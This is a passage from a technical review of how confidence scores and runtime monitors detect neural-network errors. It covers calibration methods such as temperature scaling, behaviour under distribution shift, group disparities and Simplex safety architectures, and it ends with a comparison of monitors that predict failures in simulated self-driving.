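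These results depend on the measure used. By AUROC, ConfidNet was better than MC dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. MC dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the area under the risk-coverage curve reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the monitor ranks its errors. With the transformer, MC dropout had an area of 30.4 on the shifted tissue slides, compared with 6.3 for plain softmax (lower is better), but we can't tell from the area alone whether the classifier or the ranking was worse. Traub and colleagues later argued that the area gives too much weight to errors with high confidence, so small differences in the table mean little.

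Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make the softmax score look worse than it is. With 32-bit numbers, the usual precision, the softmax score rounds to exactly 1 when the top logit is about 18 or more above all the others, so leads of 18 and 25 give the same score. This rounding happened on 82% of the CIFAR-10 images with the transformer and lowered AUROC from 94.9% to 85.9%. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers almost entirely solves the problem. Any study that reports that another score outperforms softmax on such a network should therefore state the precision it used.

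### Medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* keeps the classifier the same wherever possible, so that differences in results come from the confidence score, whereas Jaeger and colleagues let some methods change the classifier. It compares nine scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, retina photographs and breast ultrasound. All the networks were trained with dropout, even those that did not use it at runtime, because dropout during training can affect how well the scores rank errors.

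No method consistently beat the softmax score. Ensembles of three networks were again more accurate (for example, 68.2% instead of 66.3% on images of kidney cells), but they were not consistently better at ranking their errors, as measured by AUROC. A repeat of the comparison with two other network designs gave the same result, but it left out the three methods that needed the most computation to train.

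TrustScore compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. It did well on some collections but clearly worse than softmax on the kidney cells and chest X-rays. The classes in those two collections overlapped more in the network's features, so distances between features predicted errors poorly.

Monitors could reach an AUROC above 0.75 on every collection, far better than chance. But on most collections they missed a large share of the errors, even with false alarms on 20% of the correct predictions. A hospital could use any of these monitors to find some of the mistakes, but it could not assume that the diagnoses a monitor accepted were safe.

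### The choice of network

The studies so far compared many scores on a few networks, whereas *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared the softmax scores of 523 existing ImageNet classifiers. One vision transformer was 99% accurate on its most confident 47% of images and 95% accurate on its most confident 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach 95% however few images it accepted, because too many of its errors were among its most confident predictions.

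EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, although the latter, a smaller transformer, stayed above 95% accuracy whenever it accepted less than half of the images. A team that chose between them by overall accuracy alone would pick the wrong network for a system that may act only when it is very sure.

The architecture does not fully explain this, since some transformers with similar designs did much worse. Galil and colleagues examined whether the amount of training data or the way images were altered during training could explain the difference, but found no clear answer. The best transformer had an AUROC of 88.5%. Plex L, a larger transformer designed partly to estimate uncertainty well, reached 87.7%. Eighteen transformers scored higher than Plex L, including two with only 22 and 36 million parameters.

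In distillation, a network learns to imitate the outputs of another network, called the teacher. Galil and colleagues found that this almost always helped, and that it improved both ranking and calibration more than the other training techniques they tested, even when the teacher was worse at both.

MC dropout consistently had a lower AUROC than the same network's softmax score. The MC dropout score was the predictive entropy over 30 passes, so mean softmax might have done better.

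In their results, temperature scaling also improved AUROC for most of the 523 networks, in some cases considerably, which complicates the earlier finding that it hardly affects ranking. Most of the networks that gained needed a temperature below 1, which raises their confidence. AUROC tended to fall for overconfident networks, which need a temperature above 1.

### Why the softmax score does so well

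A monitor that may accept only a fixed share of inputs does best by accepting those whose predictions are most likely to be right. Suppose it accepts an input whose prediction has a 0.7 probability of being right and rejects one with a probability of 0.9. Swapping the two leaves the acceptance rate unchanged and reduces the expected number of errors by 0.2. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) therefore states that no score can do better than the softmax score if the softmax score equals the true probability that the prediction is right for each input.

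In practice, softmax scores are usually too high, but this doesn't matter as long as their order is right. Training also pushes the outputs toward the true class probabilities, because the usual loss is lowest when the two match. On inputs like the training data, a rival score therefore has to improve on one that training has already optimized.

Many competing monitors, such as the entropy of the softmax outputs and the gap between the two highest outputs, use the same information and often rank inputs in nearly the same order.

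None of this applies when the input is unlike the training data. The loss does not directly constrain the outputs for such inputs, so the scores can be ranked in the wrong order as well as being too high or too low.

### Different monitors miss different causes

In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) compared monitors on inputs that are difficult for different reasons. They needed ambiguous images, but standard test sets contain few. Among the 300 MNIST digits with the highest softmax entropy, they found only 18 that a person might read in two ways. They built a generator that blends features of two classes, such as a 0 and a 7, into one image. They also included such images in the training data, so that the test images would be ambiguous but still familiar to the network.

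They tested 16 monitors on four types of network, using ambiguous images, corrupted images, adversarial images (altered slightly to fool the classifier) and invalid images, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier. The table gives the AUROC for separating each group from ordinary images, first for the digit classifiers and then for the clothing classifiers.

| Monitor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
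|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Ensemble of 20, mean softmax | 0.97 / 0.90 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.64 |
| Surprise adequacy, distance-based | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| Surprise adequacy, Mahalanobis | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

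The softmax score did best on the ambiguous images and much worse on the others. The surprise scores, which measure how unusual the network's activations are, did better on the others than on the ambiguous ones. Their AUROC on ambiguous images was below 0.5, which means they tended to rate these images as more normal than the ordinary ones.

The autoencoder detected clothing as invalid input for the digit classifier almost perfectly, but it did no better than guessing when the clothing classifier received digits. Digits are apparently simple enough for an autoencoder trained on clothing to reconstruct.

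The objection from Jaeger and colleagues applies to the column for corrupted images, where AUROC measures how well a monitor detects corruption, not errors. In the 2021 experiments, the network classified 74% of the corrupted digits correctly, so a high softmax score on a corrupted but readable digit may be appropriate. Invalid images are a fairer test because every answer the network gives for them is wrong.

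Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers need several different monitors to cover all four causes. However, each monitor adds false alarms. If two monitors each reject 5% of the correct predictions and the system uses the fallback whenever either raises an alarm, it may lose up to 10% of them.

### Has the ranking changed?

The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 have not produced a new overall winner. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate scores rarely find errors better than simple ones. It also cites a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no score was best in every setting.

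Rabanser and Papernot changed the question from which score is best to what keeps any score from reaching the ideal. They prove that the distance between a monitor's accuracy at a given acceptance rate and that of a perfect ordering is at most the sum of five terms:

$$\text{gap} \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

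The first term represents ambiguity in the data, and the second represents a network too weak to learn the task. The third is the loss from ranking predictions in the wrong order. The fourth comes from the limited number of test cases, and the last covers imperfect training and distribution shift. Only the ranking term depends solely on the confidence score, so a team with noisy labels or a weak network may gain little from replacing the softmax score.

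They also checked whether a better score was possible. They trained a small network on held-out images to predict the classifier's errors from its features, then tested whether it estimated the chance of an error better than the softmax score did. On CIFAR-10 it hardly helped, so the softmax score already reflected most of the available evidence. On CIFAR-100 it helped a good deal with a single network but not with an ensemble of five. On photographs of 196 car models, only the ensemble left little room for improvement. Ensembles therefore seem to rank errors better on some difficult tasks with many classes, although they did not do so consistently on the medical images.

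A smaller test with language models shows that the gap can mislead when models differ in accuracy. On the MMLU exam questions, the gap averaged over all acceptance rates fell from 0.107 for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters to 0.082 for one with 12 billion, but the larger model was also more accurate (74.5% against 59.6%). For a model with accuracy *a*, a score unrelated to correctness has an average gap of −*a* ln *a*, which is 0.31 for the smaller model and 0.22 for the larger one. The measured gaps were 35% and 37% of these values, so the larger model's score was no better at separating correct answers from errors.

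On the quarter of the questions with the least agreement between people and models, the smaller model's softmax score had a gap of 0.316. A score unrelated to correctness has a gap of at most 0.37, whatever the model's accuracy, so the softmax score was of little use on these questions.

Changing data remain difficult for every score. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) follows malware detectors month by month, as both harmful and harmless programs change. On one data set, the 400 programs rated most uncertain each month included, on average, no more than a third of that month's errors, whichever confidence score was used. That share depends partly on the number of errors, since reviewing 400 programs can find at most 400. On another data set, the detector that found malware best was not the best at ranking its own errors, so a team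 has to test the detector and its monitor together.

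## Why does the stated confidence go wrong?

On ordinary images, the softmax score usually ranks predictions well even when its value is too high. But the value matters to anyone who reads it or sets a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is. The value can be wrong because of how the network was trained, because the inputs have changed, or because a Bayesian method rests on a poor assumption. It can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group of patients. Adjusting the score with a few hundred labeled examples can correct some of these faults, but no adjustment will correct the others.

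### Training rewards confidence

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100 in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 4.9%. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 16.5%.

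The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the first class is correct for the traffic sign with logits of 2, 1 and 0, its probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Doubling all the logits raises the probability to 0.87 and lowers the loss to 0.14 without changing the prediction. If the second class were correct, doubling the logits would increase the loss from 1.41 to 2.14. A large network eventually classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so the loss rarely penalizes larger logits. The network still makes errors on new images, but now with high confidence.

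Guo and colleagues found that late in training on CIFAR-100, the loss on test images rose while the error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. The network's answers became more accurate even as its probabilities got worse. Calibration also got worse with deeper and wider networks and with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, though Guo and colleagues say they can't claim these factors cause the problem. Overconfidence is common but not universal, since many of the ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues compared were underconfident.

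### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction undoes the growth of the logits. Temperature scaling divides all of them by one positive number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat p = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing logits of 4, 2 and 0 by a temperature *T* of 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the top class's probability from 87% to 67%. Engineers choose the *T* that minimizes the loss on labeled validation images, without changing the network's weights. The search takes a fraction of a second because *T* is a single number.

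Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible corrections, including matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix of learned weights and adds a constant to each. The table gives some of the calibration errors they measured.

| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer network | 16.5% | 1.3% | 25.5% |
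| Photographs of 200 bird species | 9.2% | 1.9% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet, 152-layer network | 5.5% | 1.9% | did not converge |
| News articles, 20 topics | 8.0% | 4.1% | 9.1% |
| Reuters news, 8 topics | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters to learn from 5,000 validation images, so it overfits. Temperature scaling does so well with a single parameter, which suggests that most of the overconfidence on familiar data comes from the overall scale of the logits.

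Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability, so every wrong prediction remains wrong. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only linear correction of the logits with this property. It also hardly changes how predictions rank by confidence, so it mainly helps people who use the confidence value itself.

A user without access to the logits can still apply temperature scaling by raising each class probability to the power 1/*T* and dividing the results by their sum. This gives exactly the same probabilities as scaling the logits. For the sign, with *T* = 2, the square roots of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 divided by their sum are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, calculated from the unrounded values.

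Temperature scaling can fail if the validation set contains no errors. The loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the corrected network gives every prediction a confidence of 100%. This is a risk when the network is accurate and the validation set is small. For example, a network with an error rate of 1% has a 37% chance of classifying all of 100 validation images correctly. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring a temperature of at least 1, so that the correction can never make the network more confident.

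### Calibration lost in fine-tuning

A different approach is to keep the network from becoming overconfident. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked calibration during training and found that it was best early on. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the calibration error was lowest at epoch 60 of 200. After that, accuracy improved only slightly, while the network's confidence on images that had been doubtful at epoch 60 gradually rose to nearly the same level as on clear ones.

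They found the same pattern when fine-tuning language models (training an existing model further on a specific task). After ordinary fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, Llama3-8B answered 81% of the ARC-Challenge set correctly, with a calibration error of 17%. To reduce this error, Xie and colleagues save a copy of the model from the point where calibration was best, then train again with penalties for departing from the saved model's predictions and from the class probabilities implied by its features. This reduced the calibration error to 3.6% with almost the same accuracy.

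The method requires extra training, and the main comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which takes much less computation. On CIFAR-100, Xie and colleagues reached a calibration error of 1.3%, about what Guo and colleagues got on a different network with temperature scaling, which fits a single number. The stronger argument for the new method comes from unfamiliar questions. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy science questions and tested it on common-sense questions, the model was right 72% of the time with a calibration error of 25%. If that gap was all overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 97%. Their method cut the error to 12%, which is still too large for anyone who takes the stated confidence at face value.

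### Calibration decays as the inputs shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large study of this problem. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test set, applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, replacing some of the categories in its input with random ones to simulate change over time. The table gives the median calibration error over the shifted test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

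| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | MC dropout | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7% / 28.8% | 4.9% / 18.0% | 3.4% / 17.4% | 3.7% / 11.0% |
| ImageNet | 10.2% / 16.4% | 7.2% / 12.9% | 4.3% / 10.9% | 3.2% / 5.3% |
| Advertisement clicks | 9.7% / 13.5% | 11.3% / 14.9% | 8.5% / 11.6% | 10.0% / 14.1% |

Every method got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling had worked well on clean images and still helped on distorted ones, but much less at the upper quartile. On the advertisement data it did more harm than good. Ensembles held up best on images. A single network with twice as many filters per layer was no better calibrated than the original under medium or strong shift, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone. But the larger network still uses less computation than ten separate ones, so the comparison was not quite equal.

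One temperature is not enough to correct the network's confidence in all conditions. For example, suppose the two logits of a two-class network differ by 4 on clear images, where it is right 88% of the time, and by 3 in fog, where it is right 60% of the time. A temperature of 2 gives the correct confidence of 88% on clear images but 82% in fog. A temperature of 7.4 gives the correct 60% in fog but only 63% on clear images. The network's confidence drops too little in fog, and dividing all the logits by the same number can't fix that.

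Stated confidence is even less reliable when inputs come from classes the network was not trained on. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten groups of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those groups and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

### When the errors become confident

A monitor can still work when all the confidence scores are too high, as long as wrong predictions score lower than right ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for satellite and aerial images. They trained a linear classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of features. Eight of the encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, and most of the others from ordinary photographs.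 The test images had simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels.

Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth, where cloud covered nearly everything. A good monitor would reject almost all predictions at the fifth level, but nearly every classifier became more overconfident as conditions got worse. The gain in accuracy from rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions fell toward zero. For four of the 16 encoders, it turned slightly negative under heavy cloud or noise, meaning the rejected predictions were right more often than the accepted ones.

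Part of this decline follows from the lower accuracy itself. If a classifier has accuracy *a*, rejecting a tenth of its predictions can at best remove only errors, which raises accuracy to *a*/0.9. The largest possible gain is therefore 9.3 points at 84% accuracy but only 1.7 points at 15%. The excess area under the risk-coverage curve is a more informative measure of the ranking, and it rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud and 0.201 at the fifth. At those accuracies, a score unrelated to correctness would give roughly 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28. By this estimate, confidence achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over a random order on clean images, half at the third level and under a third at the fifth.

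Lehmann and colleagues suggest that a classifier can be overconfident because the encoder's features change too little when the input is corrupted. In their tests, features from encoders trained on satellite and aerial images changed less under corruption, perhaps because training had made these encoders insensitive to it. The linear classifier then received nearly the same features as before, so its confidence stayed about the same even though the features had lost the information it needed. For these encoders, 14% of the test images had features that moved more than the median, a confidence above 90% and a wrong answer, compared with 6% for encoders trained on photographs. The evidence is a correlation across a small number of encoders that also differ in size and design. One of them, Panopticon, had features that changed little but was the least overconfident of all.

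None of the three remedies tested solved the problem. Temperature scaling left the satellite encoders with a calibration error of 40% at the third level of cloud, which is unsurprising because the temperature was fitted to 400 clean images. Ensembles helped somewhat, but less than the earlier study suggested they would, probably because their five members were linear classifiers that all used the same frozen features. If those features no longer show that a field is under cloud, retraining the last layer five times will not recover that information. The third remedy, replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 3.6% to 10.8%.

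### Bayesian methods that miss the gap between clusters

Practical Bayesian methods replace the true posterior with a simpler distribution, and the simplification can remove the very uncertainty that a monitor needs.

In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied training data that form two separate clusters, such as measurements of a machine at low and high speed but none in between. A good method should be sure near both clusters and less sure in the gap. They proved that MC dropout can't do this in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, if it does not also drop inputs. On the line between any two points, the variance of its predictions never exceeds the larger of the variances at the two ends. A similar limit holds on certain lines for variational networks that treat all weights as independent, where the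 variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends.

The cause is the independence of the random weights. Take a network with one input *x*, two hidden units and a constant *b*:

$$f(x) = b + w_1\max(0, x) + w_2\max(0, -x)$$

Suppose there are data at *x* = −1 and *x* = 1. At *x* = 1 the output is *b* + *w*₁. If *b* and *w*₁ vary independently, the variance of the output is the sum of their variances. At *x* = 0, in the middle of the gap, the output is *b* alone, so its variance can be no larger than at *x* = 1, and the network's stated confidence must be at least as high in the gap as at the data.

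Allowing the weights to depend on each other removes this limit. If *b* varies widely but *w*₁ and *w*₂ always equal −*b*, the output is exactly 0 at both data points and varies widely in between. The true posterior contains such dependencies. In experiments with near-exact sampling, Foong and colleagues found clearly higher uncertainty in the gap, so the overconfidence there comes from the approximation, not from Bayesian reasoning. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) tested a variational method that allows dependencies. It gave higher uncertainty in the gap, as it should, but slightly too much uncertainty near the data.

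The theorem does not apply to deeper networks, and Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, both methods can in principle represent any continuous pattern of uncertainty. But ordinary training did not produce the right pattern. The standard deviation between the clusters was often about a tenth of its proper size, and adding layers did not help. When they started training from a solution with the right uncertainty, training removed it, so the training objective is at least part of the cause.

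They also tested the effect of relying on these estimates to choose training data. On ship propulsion data with 14 inputs, they used each method to repeatedly pick the example with the highest estimated uncertainty, add its label to the training data and retrain. After 50 choices, exact inference in a very wide network had an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when examples were chosen at random. The variational network with one hidden layer had an error of 0.94, against 0.15 for random choices, and MC dropout had 0.69 against 0.22. Always predicting the average would give an error near 1. The variational network had chosen no examples from some clusters that lay between others. A monitor using the same uncertainty estimates would accept predictions in those clusters without any data to support them.

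Foong and colleagues consider the problem most relevant to tasks with few input variables, where new cases often fall between old ones. Images have thousands of input variables, so it is less clear how much the problem matters there. Ovadia and colleagues found MC dropout fairly well calibrated on distorted photographs.

### Accurate posteriors that fail under shift

A more exact posterior is not always safer. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain why the near-exact Bayesian average for CIFAR-10 had done so badly on corrupted images. On clean images, the Bayesian average was more than five percentage points more accurate than a single ordinary network, but on the most heavily pixelated images it was right only 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

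The MNIST dataset of handwritten digits provides the clearest example. The corner pixels of its images are always black, with a value of zero. Multiplying them by the network's first-layer weights always gives zero, so the training data provide no information about those weights. By Bayes' rule, their posterior is the same as their prior, so every sampled network has random weights there. This has no effect until an image has a bright corner. If 100 such pixels rise from 0 to 0.5 and their weights have a standard deviation of 1, each first-layer unit receives an additional random input with a standard deviation of 5, which can outweigh the input from the digit.

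Ordinary training avoids this problem because it penalizes large weights. The penalty shrinks any weight that has no effect on the network's predictions to zero, so the corner doesn't influence its output. The same happens in each member of a deep ensemble, which helps explain why ensembles kept an accuracy above 90% on foggy and brightened digits while one version of the Bayesian network did no better than guessing. Izmailov and colleagues show that the same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. They address it with a prior that keeps weights small in the directions in which the training images do not vary.

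These results measure accuracy, not calibration. The sampled networks have different random weights, so they may well disagree on a picture with a bright corner, which would lower the average confidence. The monitor would then work, but it would send the fallback many images that an ordinary network classifies correctly. Ignoring the corners also has a drawback, because the network then can't trigger an alarm when something new appears there.

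### Averages that hide a failing group

A monitor can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy for one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using data where networks learn a misleading shortcut. One of their five tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a tube that shows on the X-ray, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

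In all five tasks, average accuracy rose as the monitor rejected more predictions, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained much less. In a language task, where the network judged whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting half of all predictions raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next group's from 77% to 95%. On photographs of celebrities, where the network had linked hair color to gender, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. On the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. MC dropout gave similar results.

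Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the confidence score if the prediction is right and the negative of that score if it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the predictions with margins closest to zero. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is also 1. On their scale, that threshold corresponds to a softmax score of 0.88 in a two-class task.

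| Group | Average margin | Accuracy without monitor | Acceptance rate | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Minority | −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

If the minority makes up 5% of the inputs, rejecting doubtful predictions raises overall accuracy from 82% to 94%, so a team that looks only at the average will see an improvement. But accuracy in the minority falls, because most of the confident predictions there are wrong. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad class of symmetric curves, including this one, raising the threshold steadily increases a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and decreases it if it starts below.

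Separate thresholds for each group would not solve this. In the example, every threshold leaves the minority with an accuracy of 40% or less, so the only safe setting is to reject the whole group. Jones and colleagues instead trained networks to do as well as possible on their worst group. This made accuracy similar across groups, and rejection then improved accuracy in every group. However, the training requires group labels, and a hospital may not know which shortcut its network has learned.

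### Equal scores with unequal chances of error

The same problem exists on a smaller scale in a network with perfect calibration. Suppose 200 predictions have a confidence of 80% and 160 of them are right, so the score is calibrated. But 100 of the images might be sharp, with 95 right predictions, and the other 100 blurred, with 65. At a rejection cost of 0.25, Chow's rule accepts everything above 75%, so the monitor accepts all 200, although rejecting the blurred ones would lower the total loss.

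*Beyond calibration* (2022) calls the resulting loss the grouping loss, and gives examples of classifiers that are accurate and calibrated but still have a high grouping loss. For squared error, this loss is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same score, which is 0.15² = 0.0225 in this example.

Recalibration can't reduce this loss, because it assigns one new number to each old score, and the sharp and blurred images have the same score. The monitor needs information besides the score. If blur is the cause, an uncertainty wrapper that measures blur can separate the two groups. If the cause is unknown, an error predictor trained on the network's features may find it.

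### Better calibration, worse detection

Some methods improve calibration by changing how the network trains, for example by penalizing very confident predictions. Fei Zhu and colleagues reported in 2022 that most of the popular calibration methods they tested were useless for detecting errors or made detection worse. A penalty on high confidence lowers the scores of easy, correct predictions as well as those of errors. If the scores of correct predictions fall further, average confidence moves closer to accuracy, but correct predictions become harder to tell apart from errors.

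Xie and colleagues more recently found a similar pattern, although for unfamiliar inputs rather than errors. They trained a network on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, using several calibration methods, and measured how well the network's score separated ordinary test images from images in other datasets.

| Training method | Calibration error | AUROC, CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar | AUROC, CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar |
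|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.5% | 85.0% | 83.6% |
| MbLS | 1.4% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| BalCAL | 1.5% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| PLP | 2.1% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| MaC-Cal | 1.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Xie and colleagues' method | 1.4% | 86.5% | 84.8% |

Four methods reduced the calibration error by more than half but made the network worse at recognizing unfamiliar images. The method from Xie and colleagues improved both, so the two goals do not have to conflict. Results were mixed for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where PLP and MaC-Cal improved both measures. A team that chooses a training method by its calibration error could therefore get a worse monitor and not notice unless it also measured how well the network recognizes unfamiliar images.

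### What calibration data can repair

Labeled examples can correct a confidence score that is too high by about the same amount everywhere, as typically happens after long training. Examples from new conditions can also correct for a known shift. In the satellite experiments, engineers could have used labeled images with clouds to fit a temperature for cloudy conditions, which could have lowered the average confidence at the third level to the true accuracy of 34%. A monitor that requires 90% confidence would then reject nearly everything. That is the right decision, but the system would still need a better network or another sensor to work on cloudy days.

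If right and wrong predictions have the same scores, more labels can't make the score separate them. Labels can reveal that a group of patients has an error rate of 60%, and a hospital can then send the whole group to a doctor, but the score still can't identify which of those patients the network has misread. Other parts of the network may contain information that an error predictor can use to identify them. But if the network turns a healthy and a sick patient's X-rays into the same features, no score computed from those features can distinguish the two patients, and neither can an ensemble whose members share those features. Distinguishing them then requires evidence from outside the network, such as a different kind of scan or a model trained on other data.

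People can also construct inputs that make a network more confident in a wrong answer, and a random sample of ordinary inputs will not contain them.

Engineers can directly test each condition they can name by labeling a few hundred inputs from it and examining those inputs separately. If the confidence is too high but AUROC within that condition is good, a new temperature or threshold will be enough. If AUROC is close to 0.5, it is better to look for a different source of evidence, or send all such inputs to the fallback, than to keep adjusting the score.

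## Can a monitor act in time in a car, a robot or a simulation?

A network that steers a car changes what its camera sees next, unlike a photo classifier, whose answer has no effect on the next picture. Suppose a car is traveling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 meters per second) and a steering error turns it two degrees away from its lane. It then moves almost half a meter sideways every second. After two seconds, the camera shows the road from an angle that was rare in the training data, so the next steering error may be larger.

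The monitor has to raise the alarm while the fallback can still prevent an accident. If the fallback is to brake at 6 meters per second squared, the car needs 2.2 seconds and 15 meters to stop, so an alarm one second before it leaves the road comes too late. If the score takes half a second to compute, the car travels another 6.7 meters before it starts to brake. The fallback must also be safe, and stopping in a tunnel or a fast lane may not be.

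### A complex controller with a simple backup

Control engineers often use the Simplex architecture, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes as having three components. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A backup controller performs less well, but its designers can guarantee that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the backup if the first controller's actions could lead to danger, so nobody has to verify the neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the network's authority to situations where the assumptions behind its use still hold.

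Suppose a delivery robot drives toward a wall at speed *v*, and its backup brakes with deceleration *a*. If the decision module checks the distance every *t* seconds, it has to switch to the backup as soon as the free distance falls to

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,t.$$

At 2 meters per second, with a deceleration of 2 meters per second squared and ten checks per second, that distance is 1.2 meters. If the robot has more room than this at one check, it can still stop in time at the next, so it never hits the wall, whatever the network outputs.

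The safety guarantee depends on the backup controller, which can be hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this verification. The paper proves that its architecture is safe even if both controllers sometimes give unsafe commands, and demonstrates it with neural networks that keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding.

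False alarms do more harm if the network can't regain control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently after a switch. Their design adds a way to switch back and retrains the network on situations where its proposed action was unsafe.

The decision module also needs accurate information about obstacles. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency brake that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser can measure the distance to both but can't tell them apart, and a car that stopped for every object would be little use. The brake therefore needs a neural network to interpret the camera image, and the decision module is only as reliable as that network's output. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex design to perception for this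 reason. A low-confidence monitor can also check the network's output, but it doesn't provide the Simplex guarantee, because the network stays in control whenever the monitor misses an error.

### Warnings before a simulated car leaves the road

SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor for self-driving cars, was designed to predict accidents from the camera images that come before them. Its developers tested it in the Udacity driving simulator, where they could add rain, snow and darkness. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports a false-alarm rate of 1% in ordinary driving. The developers also published 765 labeled episodes in which a simulated car crashed or left the road. ThirdEye, a later monitor from some of the same researchers, uses attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the driving network.

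In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared both monitors with MC dropout and deep ensembles. The driving network, NVIDIA's DAVE-2, predicts a steering angle from a front-camera image. They trained it on more than 32,000 images from sunny drives, labeled with a human driver's steering angles. The uncertainty score is the variance of the predicted angle over repeated passes with dropout or over the members of an ensemble. They took the highest score in each one-second window and set the thresholds using only sunny drives, so the monitors needed no examples of failures.

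The test data came from more than 70 simulated drives, in which the car left the track 265 times. Some drives had severe weather or darkness, and others had milder rain, fog or snow. A third group had sunshine but a faulty driving network, for example one that was poorly trained. The table gives averages over the three groups.

| Monitor | Failures caught 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | Share of alarms that were genuine | Time per image |
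|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
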